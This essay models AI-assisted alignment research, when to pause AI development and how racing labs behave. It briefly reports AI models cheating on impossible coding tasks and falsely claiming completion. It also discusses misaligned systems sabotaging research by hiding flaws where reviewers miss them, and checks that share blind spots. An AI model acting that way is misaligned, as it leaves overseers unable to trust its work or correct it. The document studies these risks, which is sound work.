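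Some errors are already common on hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, tried to cheat in 45 percent of attempts at coding tasks that were impossible to do properly. GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29 percent of samples. These rates come from tests designed to provoke the behaviour, so they are not estimates of 1 − q. People can currently catch most such errors fairly easily, but that may change as the work becomes harder to verify.

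A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound, because the papers may share an assumption. Suppose people start with even odds that a new agent is scheming. Ten papers then find no sign of it, and each finding is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would have found nothing whether or not the agent was scheming. The chance is then about 1 in 6. Another hundred papers based on the same assumption would hardly lower it.

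The threshold model adds up units of research as if each contributed something new. If copies of one AI write most of the papers, their mistakes are likely to be similar, and the sum can grow much faster than people's knowledge. Bowkis and colleagues say that current methods for helping humans supervise difficult AI work do not solve this. People can break a question into smaller ones that are easier to judge, but they still have to combine the answers, which requires knowing how the uncertainties in those answers are related.

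Anthropic's 2025 plan *Putting up Bumpers* proposes testing early systems repeatedly and correcting what goes wrong. It relies on half a dozen largely independent checks, none reliable enough alone. These include examining a model's internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring the model after release.

Adding independent checks makes a misaligned model much less likely to pass them all. Suppose each check misses a misaligned model 30 percent of the time, and the developers' first ten models are all misaligned. With two independent checks, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one of these models passes both. With six, the chance that at least one passes them all is less than 1 percent. But if the checks share a blind spot, adding more helps much less, for the same reason that adding papers did not help above. Anthropic also expects the approach to start failing once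 systems are far better than humans at reasoning, particularly about AI safety.

### Deliberate underperformance

The errors discussed so far are unintentional, but a misaligned system might also do poor alignment research on purpose, either by holding back good ideas or by producing flawed work. In the model, holding back ideas lowers the alignment multiplier because the research never appears. People can see how little research they have, though they may wrongly conclude that the system isn't capable of more. Flawed work lowers q, which people may not notice.

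Deliberate flaws are more dangerous than accidental ones, even at the same value of q. An accidental flaw may fall in a part of the research that doesn't matter, but a system sabotaging the project would put flaws where they did the most harm. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's code, where a review that reliably catches accidental bugs may miss one that the employee is trying to hide.

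Carlsmith finds it plausible that the first systems able to do this research won't be scheming, if they resemble the models of 2025. If they are scheming, he thinks people may be able to detect or prevent it. As a last resort, people could use systems they don't trust, but only for research they can check very thoroughly. He calls this scary and thinks anyone who tries it should stop once they have found a way to rule out scheming. It also suits experimental and mathematical work much better than conceptual research, where people would have to trust the system more.

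### When checking becomes the limit

Mathematical proofs should be the easiest research to check, since a proof is either valid or not. Even so, AI has led the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, to adopt new rules on papers for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them.

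STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two years before 2027. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules, and the conference lists 1,665 submissions. The programme committee has 99 members, so if only one of them read each paper, each member would have about 17 to read, compared with 8 at the old volume.

Each author may now submit at most five papers. The authors must be human and named, and the papers are public. Authors and reviewers can use AI but have to disclose how. Every submission also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

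Under that last rule, STOC may reject a correct proof because its authors can't explain it. A conference has reasons for this that an alignment project would not share, such as wanting speakers who can answer questions. The organisers also call the rules experiments, and the rules don't show how many AI-written proofs are wrong. But understanding matters to alignment too, because a valid proof about an AI system can depend on assumptions that no real system meets, and someone has to understand both the proof and the system to notice. The soundness factor therefore includes relevance as well as correctness.

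Alignment researchers who check everything will finish less research. Suppose half of the research in the running example is unsound, and people can check at most ten units a year, which is ten times what the field produces without AI. Checking becomes the limit about eight months before AI reaches the danger level. By the time AI reaches that level, researchers have checked enough to have about 6 sound units from the window and 10 in total. If they had accepted everything unchecked, they would have had 12.5 sound units but believed they had 21. Both totals fall short of a threshold of 20, but researchers would know this only if they had checked the work.

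### Whether soundness rises or falls as AI improves

AI can also do some of the checking. STOC's *Automated Pre-Submission Feedback* describes a tool, based on Google's Gemini model, that it offered authors to find technical mistakes before the deadline for its 2026 meeting. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, discusses a paper by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard that found AI-written peer reviews beat human ones on nearly every measure, at far lower cost. Musgrave thinks the paper claims too much. When he gave it to Claude Opus 5.5, the model's review was also critical.

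Even if AI writes better reviews, it may not catch the errors that matter most. A person can usually check whether a mistake reported by an AI reviewer is real, but has no such test when the reviewer reports that a paper is fine. If the same model wrote the paper, it may well overlook the same errors when reviewing it.

Bowkis and colleagues expect checking to become harder as AI improves. More capable agents can design more elaborate experiments, and a more capable misaligned system has more ways to misbehave, so researchers have more to test for. At some point AI may also invent the measures people use to judge safety. A hidden flaw in one of those measures would affect all later research that relies on it. Eventually the arguments may be too difficult for any human to follow.

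The table compares three cases, in which the soundness factor rises with capability, stays the same or falls. When it rises or falls, it does so linearly from the usefulness level to the danger level. The factor averages 50 percent across that range in all three cases.

| Soundness across the window | Sound units in the window if AI speeds up only alignment | True total | Sound units in the window if AI speeds up both equally | True total |
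|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 20% to 80% | 11.0 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Stays at 50% | 8.5 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Falls from 80% to 20% | 6.1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

If AI speeds up only alignment research, most of the work comes late in the window, so the soundness of the late work matters most. The field gets almost twice as much sound research when soundness rises over the window as when it falls. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, it makes no difference whether soundness rises or falls, because the field does the same amount of research at every level of capability.

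This also makes early tests of soundness a poor guide. Suppose AI speeds up only alignment research, and the field measures soundness at 80 percent when the window opens and assumes it will stay there. The field will expect a total of nearly 18 sound units, but if soundness falls to 20 percent, it will have only 10. A field that started at 20 percent and rose to 80 would expect about 7 units and get 15. To avoid these errors, researchers would have to keep testing throughout the window, including in the last few months, when they have the most work to check and the least time to do it.

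Soundness probably rises for research with a good metric or a repeatable experiment, since AI can run more tests and find more mistakes, but it could easily fall for conceptual research. Carlsmith hopes that progress on the first kind will help with the second, which is possible, but nobody has shown it yet. Even if building the first trustworthy systems takes little new conceptual research, someone still has to judge from all the experiments whether the next system is safe, and Carlsmith counts that judgement as partly conceptual. So the claim that the field has passed the threshold will be one of its hardest results to check.

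## Which months of delay buy the most research

A halt in AI development gives alignment researchers more time, but how much they get done depends on when the halt comes. In the running example, a one-month halt before the window opens adds 0.08 units of research. The same halt just below the danger level, where AI makes alignment research 30 times faster, adds 2.5 units. Without AI, that much research would take the field two and a half years.

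These gains do not depend on the capability multiplier, because capability research has stopped. But the same gain raises the chance of success more when the field would otherwise have less research. If AI speeds up only alignment research, the late halt raises the chance from 44 to 46 percent. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, the whole window yields only 2 units, so one extra month at the end more than doubles that total and raises the chance from 26 to 31 percent.

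During a late halt, people are exposed to systems that may already be dangerous. In the strict threshold model, nothing can go wrong below the danger level, so the last month before that level is always the best one to extend. In practice, nobody knows exactly where the danger level is, and the risk probably rises gradually as systems approach it. The hazard is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. The table shows how high the hazard would have to be during a one-month halt to cancel the benefit of the extra research, if the threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000 units.

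| When the halt comes | Units added | Break-even hazard if AI speeds up only alignment | Break-even hazard if AI speeds up both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the window | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Halfway through the window's range of capability | 0.46 | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Just below the danger level | 2.5 | 3.5% | 16% |

A late halt can therefore be worthwhile even when the hazard is high enough to make an early one a mistake. But if the hazard grows faster with capability than the alignment multiplier does, the best month to halt comes earlier. Suppose AI speeds up only alignment research, and the monthly hazard rises from 0.05 to 5 percent across the window. The best time to halt is then near the middle of the window, and a halt in the last five months does more harm than good.

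Leaving a margin for error also reduces the research gained from a delay. If a developer halted for a month when AI was three months away from the danger level, it would gain 1.6 units of research instead of 2.5.

### Bostrom's case for a late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also concludes that a pause does the most good when it comes late. He asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligent AI. He assumes that without it they would live another 40 years on average. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies. When the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 97 percent.

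When people can also wait, safety work lowers the risk, but they keep dying of other causes in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the remaining risk. In the simplest version of the model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the probability of catastrophe is above

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

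If safety work progresses faster, this bar is lower, so people should hold out for a safer launch.

Bostrom then lets the rate of progress change. Before AGI exists, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they do not know how AGI will work. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions, modify it and use it to help with the research. He expects rapid progress at first, then diminishing returns as researchers run out of easier problems. The table gives the rates he assumes, and its last column applies the formula above to each stage.

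| Stage | Length | Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Monthly cut | Keep waiting while the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% | 0.4% or 0.9% | – |
| Burst after AGI | 3.6 months | 70% | 9.5% | 2% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 2.4% | 8% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 0.4% or 0.9% | 32% or 19% |
| Very slow progress | no limit | 2% | 0.2% | 54% |

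One month of the burst removes about as much of the remaining risk as two years of work before AGI at 5 percent a year.

To calculate the best pauses, Bostrom also discounts future years by 3 percent a year, treats life after a successful launch as twice as good, and allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. In one of the eight scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, AGI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 5 percent a year until then. If a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, the best pause after AGI lasts 9.4 months. At 50 percent it lasts 1.3 years, and at 95 percent it lasts five years.

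In many scenarios, the best pause lasts exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, because that is when the burst and the year of fast progress end. These abrupt endings are assumptions, and so are the rates of progress, which nobody has measured. The more general result is that a pause should usually last months or a few years.

Bostrom also considers hurrying the period before AGI. His advice, which he condenses to "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to build AGI quickly and then pause before launching it. In the same scenario, with a 50 percent risk today, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch five years earlier than if AGI arrived on its normal schedule. If today's risk is 80 percent or more, hurrying no longer brings the best launch date forward.

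A fixed date is a poor plan if tests can show how dangerous the system is. Bostrom adds imperfect tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, and assumes that people do not know the initial risk. In the five-year scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In a scenario where AGI already exists, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the risk, because people launch sooner when a system keeps passing.

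The model depends heavily on the distinction between building AGI and deploying it. In the threshold model, a system that could kill everyone once deployed has already passed the danger level, and Bostrom's pause is safe only if people can contain it. His main version assigns no extra risk to the months of waiting. When he doubles the background death rate after AGI to represent a more dangerous world, the pause shrinks from 9.4 months to 3.6. If building the system were enough to cause a catastrophe, people would have to pause before AGI and would miss most of the burst.

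### Whether only living people count

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. By this measure, delay does a lot of harm, because about 170,000 people die every day, and some of them might have lived for centuries if superintelligence had come sooner. He leaves future generations for later work and says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

The length of the best pause depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose instead that only humanity's survival matters, and that everything other than AI carries a 0.1 percent risk of extinction a year. With the safety progress of the five-year scenario and a 50 percent risk from AI today, the best pause after AGI lasts about 66 years instead of 1.3.

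In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, as well as long, pleasant lives for themselves. Another argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. This reader thought the choice of ethical assumption determined the answer before the modelling began.

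Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the assumption as a complete view but thinks it could be part of a more plausible one and is worth working out separately. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. Another participant pointed to falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

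The critics are right that the assumption largely determines how long to wait. The advice to hurry towards AGI also depends on it, since delaying AGI by years does very little harm if only extinction matters. The assumption has less effect on when a short pause should happen. If only a few months of delay are possible, pausing during the burst lowers the risk most, regardless of whose interests count.

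### Hazard and safety knowledge in Gan's model

Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. In Gan's model, the danger accumulates month by month over the takeoff, which is the 18 months AI needs to climb the model's capability scale at full speed.

Gan measures safety knowledge, S, by how much it reduces the hazard. S units of knowledge multiply the hazard by e^(−S), so each additional 0.69 units halves it. The yield is the knowledge gained from one month of safety research using the usual 5 percent of the lab's compute.

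There are two kinds of hazard. State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates for as long as the system exists. Step hazard comes from training a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. Together they give

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of capability growth) × e^(−S)

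During a halt, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues. A slowdown leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard, because AI spends longer at each level. Delay therefore helps mainly if researchers use it to learn something. In Gan's scenario, holding capability research to 7.7 percent of compute instead of the usual 50 percent would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing.

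The numbers come from a scenario rather than data. Gan takes the main ones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which judged that a full-speed takeoff would carry a 75 percent risk of catastrophe and that a strict safety regime would lower it to about 40 percent. Gan represents this regime as a one-year pause at the start and chooses the yield at which the pause lowers the risk to 40 percent. This yield is 0.086 units a month, so each month of research reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

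The model assumes that a year's pause almost halves the risk, so its results are not evidence that pausing works. If that assumption holds, the model can be used to find the best time to pause. Many people would also dispute the 75 percent figure. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

### From a cap on risk to a research threshold

Suppose a regulator caps the total hazard at 0.0492 a month, which is about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each month. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the most capable system in the scenario would be 2.82 a month, enough to make catastrophe 94 percent likely within a month. This is 57 times the cap, so the lab needs

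S ≥ ln(2.82 / 0.0492) ≈ 4.05

units of safety knowledge before it finishes that system. The cap on risk has become a research threshold.

Even if the lab gives all its compute to safety research, it learns only 2.7 times as fast as usual, or 0.236 units a month. Reaching 4.05 units therefore takes at least 17.2 months of full effort. Gan allows 30 months in total, with 18 for the takeoff and 12 for delay, the 12 because a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. (Gan models the race between rival labs in a separate paper.) If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can stay within the cap and meet the deadline.

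Meeting this condition does not guarantee success, since the lab also needs compute to develop the system. Gan constructs a plan that meets both requirements. The lab first spends a year on safety research alone. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half and put the rest into safety. With the scenario's yield, this lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 2 percent. Customers get nothing until month 30, and over five years they lose 13 percent of the value of the lab's services.

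The threshold of 4.05 units depends on the regulator's cap on risk. Halving the cap adds 2.9 months of full effort, and making it ten times stricter raises the minimum from 17 to 27 months. Research that falls short of the threshold still lowers the hazard, though not to the level the regulator wanted, whereas in the strict threshold model it would be wasted.

### When to pause in Gan's scenario

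Gan's advice on timing depends on the baseline assumption that the yield does not rise with capability. In the running example, the alignment multiplier would then stay at 1, and a month's halt would add 0.08 units whenever it came.

If every month yields the same amount of knowledge, the best time to pause depends on how much danger lies ahead and how dangerous it is to wait. For a short pause followed by the same development path, the hazard saved per month is

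m × A − w

where m is the knowledge gained per month, A is the total hazard still to come and w is the state hazard of the current system, after allowing for what researchers already know. At the start of the takeoff, A is 1.39 and w only 0.002, so a month's pause at the usual level of safety research saves 0.117. As AI advances, less hazard lies ahead and waiting becomes more dangerous. From month 15.9 onwards, a pause adds more risk than it removes.

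A later pause could be better if more capable AI makes safety research more productive, or if early knowledge loses its value, for instance because methods that worked on weaker systems fail on stronger ones. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability research compute to safety and afterwards resumes at its old pace.

| Yield at the end of the takeoff | Early knowledge that survives to the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
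|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Pausing at once is best even if the yield triples. The best start moves substantially, to month 9.2, only if half of the early knowledge is also lost, and waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 percent. Losing half the knowledge raises the risk far more than choosing the wrong month does, since it doubles the risk that remains after an immediate pause.

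A tripling yield has so little effect partly because most of the increase comes late. Capability grows slowly for most of the takeoff, so the yield has risen by only about a fifth by month 9.2. By month 15 it has risen by 70 percent, but only three months of the takeoff remain and waiting is already risky. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best start in the last row moves to month 26 and lowers the risk from 31 to 25 percent.

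A cap on monthly hazard can require an even later pause. Under the assumptions of the last row, no 12-month pause of this kind meets the cap of 0.0492. With a looser cap of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 qualify. Knowledge from an earlier pause would fade too much to protect people from the final systems, and by the start of a later pause the hazard would already have exceeded the cap.

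The table covers only a single year-long pause at one level of capability. Gan also tests a rule under which the lab runs at full speed until the hazard reaches a cap, then slows just enough to stay there and moves the freed compute to safety. Almost all the delay under this rule comes late. In the baseline, a year of late slowing leaves the risk at 64 percent, compared with 20 percent for a year-long pause near the start. If the yield triples, the late slowdown leaves a risk of only 10 percent, while the early pause still leaves 20 percent. If safety research instead becomes more productive as the lab's compute grows, the risk is 1 percent with the late slowdown and 7 percent with the early pause.

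A lab gains little from a rising yield if it stops for a year at one dangerous level. It gains much more if it slows down over the whole final stretch, because it then does a lot of its research where the yield is highest. Gan's model therefore does not show that early delay is still best when AI greatly improves safety research.

### Why Bostrom and Gan disagree

Bostrom's and Gan's assumptions differ most on how much safety research speeds up. In Bostrom's model, the arrival of AGI makes each month of work 11 to 23 times as effective, depending on the scenario, but only for 3.6 months. In Gan's model, the monthly yield of research at most triples, but it is high from the start. The baseline yield of 0.086 units a month removes 64 percent of the remaining hazard in a year, close to the 70 percent rate that Bostrom assumes only for those 3.6 months. A lab already making progress at nearly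 that rate has little reason to wait for better systems.

They also differ in when the danger arises. Bostrom concentrates the risk from AI at launch, so a month of waiting does about as much harm before AGI as after it. Gan's hazard builds up throughout the takeoff. Before allowing for safety knowledge, the state hazard rises about 1,200-fold, from 0.002 to 2.82 a month. A threefold rise in yield could not outweigh that increase.

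Gan and Bostrom disagree less about how capable AI should be at the time of the pause than the words "early" and "late" suggest. Gan's takeoff begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. Such a system would almost certainly speed up alignment research, so month 0 is already inside the window. Gan's result therefore supports pausing near the start of the dangerous stretch, but not before AI becomes useful. Bostrom favours pausing at the end of that stretch, with a finished system that people keep contained.

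The running example is closer to Bostrom on research speed, because the alignment multiplier rises thirtyfold. But it doesn't specify the hazard below the danger level, which makes Gan's late pauses so risky. Choosing between an early and a late pause requires knowing whether the alignment multiplier or the hazard rises faster with capability, and nobody has measured either.

### Saving restraint for the window

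People may be able to slow AI development for only a limited time before political support or a developer's lead runs out. Carlsmith suggests saving some of that delay for the window. A month of delay just below the danger level yields 30 times as much research as a month before the window. Counting only research, a month is therefore worth saving until then if the chance of being able to use it is better than one in 30. For a month in the middle of the window, the chance has to be better than about one in five.

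Carlsmith's doubts about the window weaken the case for saving delay until then. If there is no window, a month of delay yields 0.08 units whenever it comes, so saving it gains nothing. If people cannot tell whether they are in the window, they might keep saving the delay until AI has already passed the danger level.

Bostrom also gives two political reasons why timing matters. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If campaigners call for a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, people may take later warnings less seriously. Both are reasons to wait, but the second also applies to a call made during the window, since the danger might still look hypothetical then.

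He most favours a pause in which the leading developer voluntarily uses up its lead. This needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He estimates that current leads are a few months, which would be about long enough for the burst in his model but not for the year of fast progress after it.

Pauses that governments impose could last longer, but Bostrom lists many ways in which they could backfire:

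- Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or continue in secret.
- An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent alignment research.
- Badly designed rules could produce paperwork that crowds out real safety work.
- Enforcement could require a powerful system of control, which might outlast the pause.
- A temporary pause could become permanent, so that nobody ever gets the benefits of superintelligence.

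Bostrom does not estimate how likely these possibilities are. In the threshold model, if work moves elsewhere, AI reaches the danger level on nearly the same date, but the most careful developers have given up the systems most useful for research.

### Pauses that build up a later jump

A pause may stop developers from training more capable systems while chips and algorithms keep improving. When the pause ends, developers can use all those improvements at once, and capability may jump. Bostrom warns that such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, and that people would have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on ordinary consumer hardware, which would make it almost impossible to control.

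In the running example, a jump can easily outweigh the benefit of an early pause. Suppose a year-long halt before the window adds one unit, but the build-up then lets AI cross the window in one year instead of two. If AI speeds up only alignment research, the window yields 8.5 units instead of 17. AI still reaches the danger level at the end of year 6, but the total falls from 21 units to 13.5.

Gan finds that catching up after a pause can reduce risk. A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff delays its end by only about five months, because the lab resumes with four times as much compute. Even if safety research achieves nothing during the pause, the risk of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, because the lab then spends less time at the most dangerous levels. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk.

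This result assumes that the danger of each advance depends only on its size. If rapid advances are more dangerous than slow ones of the same size, catching up could increase the risk. The result also leaves out what researchers could have learned during the months the lab skips. When safety research does work, Gan finds that the risk after a year-long pause near the start is 15 percent if the lab resumes at its old pace and about 20 percent if it uses its extra compute to catch up.

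A jump reduces total research less if the halt comes at the end of the window, because the field has done most of its work by then. But the jump would take AI straight past the danger level, so a late halt has to last until the field reaches the research threshold.

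## Competition between developers inside the window

A developer that stops just below the danger level gains time only until a rival crosses that level. Competition can also bring AI to that level sooner, because a developer that fears losing its lead has a reason to hurry.

### Faster progress and better assistants

Suppose rivalry makes capability grow twice as fast throughout the running example, and AI speeds up only alignment research. The four years before the window shrink to two, so the field loses 2 units. The window shrinks from 24 months to 12, so the field loses another 8.5. That is 0.7 units for each month lost from the window, compared with 0.08 for each month lost before it. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, the window shrinks from about 7 months to 3.5. The field then loses only 1 unit there, which is still more than three times as much per lost month as before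 the window.

These losses arise because, as *Against racing to AGI* points out, researchers can use each generation of AI for only half as long when capability grows twice as fast. But they also get better assistants sooner. The paper lists this among the arguments for racing, along with the worry that findings about weak systems may not hold for strong ones.

At any given date, alignment research is further along with a race than without one. If the race begins when the window opens and AI speeds up only alignment research, the field has 12.5 units by the end of year 5, compared with 6.6 at the normal pace. But AI has also reached the danger level by then. At the normal pace, AI reaches that level a year later, when the field has 21 units.

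Getting better assistants sooner helps only if the deadline is a date rather than a level of capability. Suppose a careless developer will reach the danger level at the end of year 6 whatever anyone else does. If a careful developer almost reaches that level by the end of year 5, then stops and lets the whole field use its systems, the total would rise to about 42 units by the end of year 6.

Competition also draws people and computing power towards capability research. *Against racing to AGI* mentions reports that OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the 20 percent of computing power it had promised. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. If a race halved both the length of the window and the share of AI labour that goes to alignment, the window would yield about 4 units instead of 17, ignoring diminishing returns. Companies can also move people towards safety work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期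 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others.

A race also makes some of the finished research less useful. Much safety research measures how dangerous a system is, which helps little if the developer feels unable to stop when the system turns out to be dangerous.

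### The first race model

Formal models of this problem go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes their model, each firm chooses a level of safety, and more safety lowers its score in the race. The firm with the highest score wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of safety. A number from 0 to 1, called enmity, measures how much firms mind losing to a rival, with 1 meaning that losing is as bad as a disaster.

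When two firms know each other's capability, enmity is 1, and each point of safety lowers a firm's score by one point, the weaker firm has nothing to lose by cutting its safety to zero. The stronger firm can then keep only as much safety as its lead and still win. With a lead of 0.3, it wins with a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

In this model, firms choose only once, so they cannot slow down in response to a rival's actions. Safety is a burden on the firms, whereas in the threshold model it is research that accumulates. Later models of competition do include change over time.

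### Three labs in Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds rivals to the takeoff model described in the previous section. Each of three labs chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research, devotes 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A lab that finishes the takeoff earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

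When the labs race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan compares this with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff. Under that rule, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk is 5.8 percent, or 4.1 percent if the rule also raises the safety share to 25 percent. At the usual yield, 69 months of safety research reduce the hazard of the final systems about 380-fold, whereas 18 months reduce it less than fivefold.

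Two incentives make racing labs go faster than the rule would allow. One is the contest for the prize. The other is that each lab ignores the danger its speed imposes on the others, which economists call an externality. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both. (The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

| What the labs take into account | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
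|---|---|---|---|
| The prize and a third of the danger they add | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize and all the danger they add | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first, and a third of the danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

To see why the prize matters so much, consider how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before labs accept it. Under the common rule this hurdle is just the monthly discount rate, r, which is 0.0025. For N racing labs it is

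N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083. That is 33 times the hurdle under the common rule, and the prize accounts for most of it.

Gan removes two incentives, the prize for winning and labs' neglect of some of the danger they add, and how much of the extra risk is attributed to the prize depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If labs already count all the danger they add, removing the contest closes only 39 percent. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed, including the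 prize.

If only one lab adopts the share that the common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is only about a quarter of what all three labs could achieve together.

Requiring more safety research lowers the risk, but the labs undo part of the benefit by doing more capability research. When they must spend 25 percent of their compute on safety, they put all the rest into capability, and the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. If they had kept capability research at 50 percent, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent. Real labs would probably react less strongly, since the labs in the model don't care about revenue and leave no compute for customers.

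When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25 percent, the common rule cuts it to 3.8 percent, and the hurdle for racing labs is only 7 times the hurdle under the common rule. The contest then accounts for 44 percent of the gap, down from 65 percent, and the shared danger becomes the larger cause. These shares are averages over the two orders in which the two causes can be removed.

Gan assumes most of the important inputs. The figures for the takeoff again come from the AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research, and sets κ to the value that produces that share. The model therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be if the other assumptions were right, but it isn't evidence that a prize drives the race. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no prize is needed,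 because impatience and the externality alone would push labs past 50 percent.

As in Gan's earlier paper, the productivity of safety research does not change as AI improves. The constant research share also rules out a late slowdown, which did best in that paper when AI made safety research more productive.

If labs published every capability finding immediately, the race in Gan's model would also end, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear all the danger it added. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

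### When firms can respond to each other

The labs in Gan's model each commit to one speed, so none can offer to slow down on the condition that the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g between those limits. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

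If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, because the danger is too small to justify giving up growth.
- When λ is between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are stable. Pacing means keeping level with the safety threshold.
- When λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable but permanent racing is not. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

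In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is equivalent to a constant 0.9. Each firm would earn 16 percent more if both paced than if both raced. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns slightly less than it would by racing, so if each firm expects the other to race, both will. Trust between the firms could change the outcome, even though their profits and risks stay the same.

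Fudenberg and Koh's model does not include AI speeding up safety research, but its formulas suggest what would happen if it did. Faster safety progress alone makes restraint easier. With g at 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and permanent racing is no longer stable at a hazard of 0.9. If AI instead doubled the speed of both capability and safety progress, the cutoffs would double to 1 and 2, and only racing would be stable at that hazard. A firm would then give up twice as much growth for each month of restraint, for the same reduction in danger. In a window where AI speeds up both, firms may find it hardest to hold back when progress is fastest, unless the hazard rises as quickly.

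Restraint also has to start early enough. If safety is far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing, because it would be in danger for a long time while waiting for safety to catch up.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm that can hide its best systems can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay before discovery is short enough. Outside evaluators can shorten that delay, which helps slow the race, as well as check safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators access similar to an employee's and called on governments to require the same of other companies.

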